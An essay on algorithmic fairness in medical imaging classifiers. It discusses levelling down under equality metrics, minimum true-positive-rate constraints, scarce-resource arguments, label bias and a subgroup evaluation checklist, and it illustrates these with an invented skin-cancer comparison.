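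Tan and colleagues did not test the large models on medical images because they could not get the calibrated probabilities they wanted for AUC. They did test CLIP, an older and much smaller model, on the skin datasets. A bias-corrected version had an AUC gap of 2.2 points on HAM10000, about half of ERM's, but its overall AUC was 52.5.

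## Whether equal but worse performance can be justified, and what to check before use

The bias-corrected version of CLIP was nearly useless, but it was fairer than ERM if judged by the AUC gap alone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the usual fairness measures allow such results because a model can score well on them however its developer makes the groups equal. Optimising these measures tends to make the better-served group worse off, which in medicine can mean missed disease. The argument is strong for diagnosis, where finding one patient's cancer usually does not disadvantage another patient. It is weaker when treatment is scarce or the labels are biased.

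### Why equality measures lead to levelling down

Equal rates can be high or low, so developers usually choose between equally fair models by overall accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute levelling down to this combination of equality and accuracy.

Changing a classifier's least certain decisions reduces its accuracy the least. Suppose it calls patients ill when their risk is above 50%, and finds 80% of cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Calling a Black patient with a 45% risk ill adds 0.1 errors on average, because that call is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. For a patient with a 30% risk, it adds 0.4. Calling a white patient with a 55% risk healthy also adds only 0.1. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to change borderline decisions in both groups until they meet at perhaps 75%, even though missing more cancers in white patients does not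 help Black patients.

Part of the problem is that accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan equal weight. A clinic that considered a missed cancer ten times as bad would refer everyone with a risk above about 9%. An equality constraint could still worsen the better-served group's results, but the patients turned away as a result would have a risk of about 10% rather than 55%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" broadly, including cases where the worse-served group gains, as long as the other group's loss was not needed for that gain. When they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit records, rates rose for one group and fell for the other. They acknowledge that these results do not show whether the losses were necessary. The chest X-ray benchmark is better evidence of needless harm, because strong penalties lowered AUC in every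 group.

### Setting a limit on harm instead

Their alternative starts with the harm. The developer asks which error hurts patients most and sets a limit on it for every group. In cancer screening that error is missed disease, so the limit is a minimum true positive rate t:

$$\text{TPR}_g \geq t \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this a minimum rate constraint. Making the better-served group worse off does not help meet the constraint, and they accept such a loss only when another group cannot gain without it.

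They tested the idea on income records, adjusting a separate threshold for each group. As they raised the minimum share of positive decisions, the lower group's share rose until it matched the other's, and then both rose together. Accuracy was typically lower than with an ordinary equality constraint that left the same gap. These results are from training data and concern the number of positive decisions, so they do not show that the classifier became better at identifying who should receive one. Delaney and colleagues built the same kind of constraint into OxonFair and illustrated it with a minimum true positive rate of 0.7 for every group in Fitzpatrick17k.

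A minimum true positive rate is not enough by itself, because a classifier that labels everyone ill always meets it. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, argue against sending everyone for follow-up tests because resources are limited and unnecessary tests can do harm, occasionally fatal. They suggest that the people responsible agree on a limit for each group, much as they already agree on an acceptable overall sensitivity. A clinic would also need a limit on false alarms.

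Another objection to separate thresholds is that they can treat patients with the same risk differently. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends using the most accurate estimate of risk and the same threshold for everyone. If a model is calibrated in both groups, lowering the threshold for one group can mean that a patient in that group with a 7% risk gets a scan while a patient in the other group with the same risk does not. But if the model underestimates risk in one group, a lower threshold there corrects the error. Calibration within each group is therefore the first thing to check before changing thresholds.

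*OxEnsemble* (2025) favours minimum rates over equality measures in medicine, but notes that using separate thresholds for each group requires explicit group labels, which are not part of the image.

### The case for equality

Philosophers have long argued about whether equality that benefits nobody is an improvement in any respect. Strict egalitarians think it is, because they value equality in itself. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can regret a performance gap between groups without wanting to close it by missing more cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that strict egalitarianism would justify levelling down, but they find few other justifications that fit machine learning.

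One might instead value equality for its effects, such as trust. People who learn that a test works badly for their group have a good reason to avoid it. But making the test worse for everyone else would do little to regain their trust. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Black and white residents were then equally unable to use the pools, but this equality clearly did not express respect.

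Levelling down can also be used temporarily to press for change. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether the state could exclude same-sex couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for the advantaged group to force its owner to improve it for other groups. A hospital can apply the same pressure by refusing to use the model, which doesn't require giving any patient a worse diagnosis.

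A more serious objection is that guaranteeing each group a minimum may not be enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, observe that no real system gives everyone what they should have, so we must ask who bears the failures. Suppose a policy requires that at least 90% of each group get adequate care. If one group reached 100% and the other 90%, everyone without adequate care would be in the second group. Hertweck and colleagues think this may indicate structural injustice, though they grant that people can reasonably disagree and that enforcing equality could make everyone worse off.

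The two sides differ little in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider equality measures useful as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, and object mainly to using them to choose models. A hospital could follow both papers by measuring the gap between groups, investigating it, and rejecting any fix that makes anyone's diagnosis worse.

### Scarce beds and biased labels

Zong and colleagues take the view that group fairness suits scarce resources such as intensive care beds, and a proof by Goethals and colleagues supports this. If the number of places is fixed, and giving a group more places always reduces its harm, then minimizing harm to the worst-off group leads to equal harm across groups. As long as harm is unequal, moving places from a better-off group to the worst-off group would reduce the worst-off group's harm.

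For example, suppose a hospital has 300 scans to divide between two groups with 100 cancers each. With 150 scans per group, it finds 75 cancers in group A and 58 in group B. If it moves 40 scans from group A to group B, it might find 66 in each. Group A loses nine diagnoses and group B gains eight, so the hospital finds one fewer in total. Group A's loss serves a purpose, because group B needed those scans to improve. If the hospital instead left scans unused until group A also fell to 58, that would be levelling down, because group B would gain nothing.

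Equality between groups is different from equal shares for individuals. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with only 40 units available. If each person got four units, everyone would die. Feeding eight people would save as many as possible, and it would be fair between groups if members of each group had the same chance of being chosen. MEDFAIR's AUC gap cannot show whether beds go to groups fairly, because it does not measure how one group's scores compare with the other's.

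The other argument for accepting lower accuracy is that the measured accuracy may not be worth preserving. Goethals and colleagues caution that any estimate of the accuracy lost to fairness assumes correct labels. Faulty labels or a random split of the data can make a better model look worse.

Attributing a loss of measured accuracy to biased labels requires evidence about the particular dataset. The audited "no finding" labels varied in quality by age but not clearly by race, so this explanation is more plausible in a study of age than in one of race. Where experts can establish the correct labels for a sample of patients, a hospital can measure accuracy against those.

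### Gaps that may not need correcting

Zhang and colleagues advise that "not all gaps need to be corrected". Older patients' X-rays may be harder to interpret, and forcing equal performance could leave everyone worse off. They add that a developer who starts with max-min fairness, meaning the best performance for the worst-served group, can always equalize later by lowering performance for the other groups. The reverse is much harder, so developers lose little by aiming for max-min fairness first.

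The claim that some patients are harder to diagnose can also be an easy excuse for a bad model, so a hospital should ask for evidence, such as whether radiologists have the same difficulty. The performance gap may also come from the measure. Ferrante and Echeveste note that the same error lowers the Dice score more in a small structure, so a network that outlines hearts can score lower for children even if it outlines their hearts just as well.

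They also warn that equal accuracy can be misleading. People with poor access to care often have more advanced disease when they are scanned, which may make it easier to see. A model could then be equally accurate for two groups overall while being less accurate for one of them at every stage of the disease. Comparing patients at the same stage would reveal this.

### A check before use

*One Size Fits None* (2025), which examined several medical prediction tasks, calls for evaluation by subgroup before models enter clinical work. The results of the benchmarks suggest what such an evaluation should include:

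1. Compare the new model with an ERM model that had the same amount of tuning, the same augmentation and the same choice of optimisers.
2. Test both on recent patients from the hospital that will use the model. Keep these patients out of training, model selection and the choice of threshold.
3. Use the threshold that the clinic will use. Zhang and colleagues warn that training for equalised odds usually shifts the effective threshold, so decisions may no longer match clinical guidelines.
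4. For every group, report AUC, missed disease, false alarms and calibration, with confidence intervals that count patients rather than images. Put the gap and the worst group's result next to these figures. In small groups, compare the number of cases the model predicted with the number that occurred. This avoids the small-sample bias of expected calibration error, although opposite errors can cancel out.
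5. Ask specialists to check a sample of the labels in each group, including both positive and negative ones.
6. Look for causes beyond age, sex and race, such as the scanner, the clinic and the stage of disease.
7. Write the decision rule before seeing the results. It should state the smallest useful gain, the largest acceptable loss for any group, the limit on false alarms and what to do if the test is inconclusive.

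The sixth item can matter more than the choice of model. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 networks that outline brain tumours on scans from 648 patients. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure, and differences between networks for only 4% to 22%. Tumour type and the extent of surgery had large effects, while age and sex had small ones.

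### An invented example

Suppose a hospital compares three skin cancer classifiers on 2,000 patients with lighter skin, 200 of whom have cancer, and 300 with darker skin, 30 of whom have it. The classifiers are an ERM model, a mitigated model, and the same ERM model with a lower threshold for patients with darker skin. That threshold was chosen using data from patients outside this test.

| Model | Cancers found, lighter skin | Cancers found, darker skin | Gap | Cancers missed | False alarms |
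|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 180 of 200 (90%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 13 points | 27 | 300 |
| Mitigated model | 168 of 200 (84%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 1 point | 37 | 321 |
| ERM, lower threshold for darker skin | 180 of 200 (90%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 7 points | 25 | 314 |

The mitigated model found two more cancers in patients with darker skin but missed 12 more in patients with lighter skin. Anyone who looked only at the gap between the groups would still choose it.

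Even the gain of two detected cancers in darker skin is doubtful. If the mitigated model found four that ERM missed and missed two that ERM found, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the true positive rate would run from about 9 points worse to 22 points better. If, in lighter skin, it found four that ERM missed and missed 16 that ERM found, the interval would run from 2 to 10 points worse, so the harm would be much better established than the benefit. The original 13-point gap is uncertain too, with an interval from about −2 to 29 points.

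The hospital had decided to replace ERM only if the interval for patients with darker skin lay above zero, the other group lost no more than two points, and false alarms stayed below 20% in both groups. The mitigated model fails the first two conditions.

The lower threshold passes the test. The model still flags every cancer it flagged before, so it cannot find fewer, although the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 percentage points. False alarms in darker skin rise from 11% to 16%. The test needs a limit on false alarms because a hospital could otherwise pass it by referring every patient.

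Calibration is another reason to use the lower threshold for darker skin. Suppose ERM's scores predicted 196 cancers in lighter skin, where 200 occurred, but only 18 in darker skin, where 30 occurred. The model would be underestimating risk in darker skin, and the lower threshold would partly make up for that. If the model were calibrated in both groups, separate thresholds would be harder to justify.

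The hospital should still look for a cause. If five of the seven cancers that ERM missed in darker skin came from one clinic with an old camera, but only five of the 23 it found did, replacing the camera would be worth trying before any retraining.

The test is too small to rule out that the mitigated model helps patients with darker skin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true seven-point gain between two models that disagree this often, the hospital would need about 350 cancers in that group, or about 3,500 patients at the same cancer rate. Few hospitals could collect that many quickly, so several would have to pool their data while still reporting each hospital's results separately.

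### Missing demographic data

Such a check is often impossible on public data because the necessary information is missing. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers continue to use the datasets from these competitions to develop and compare methods. Only 30% of the tasks reported how many patients were male or female. Only 5% gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution, and 26% gave partial information, such as the average age.

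The information needed to find a cause was also often missing. The type of scanner or other device was not reported for 43% of tasks, and clinical details such as diagnosis or treatment history were missing for 40%. Annotator disagreement was not reported for nearly three quarters, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the labels are. Reinke and colleagues relied on public documents, so some organisers may hold unpublished data, but a hospital would benefit only if it could obtain them.

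Approved products may be no better documented. Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found no demographic reporting for the patients used to evaluate 95.5% of them. A hospital considering such a device would have to ask the manufacturer for results by group, or record its own patients' characteristics and run the test itself.
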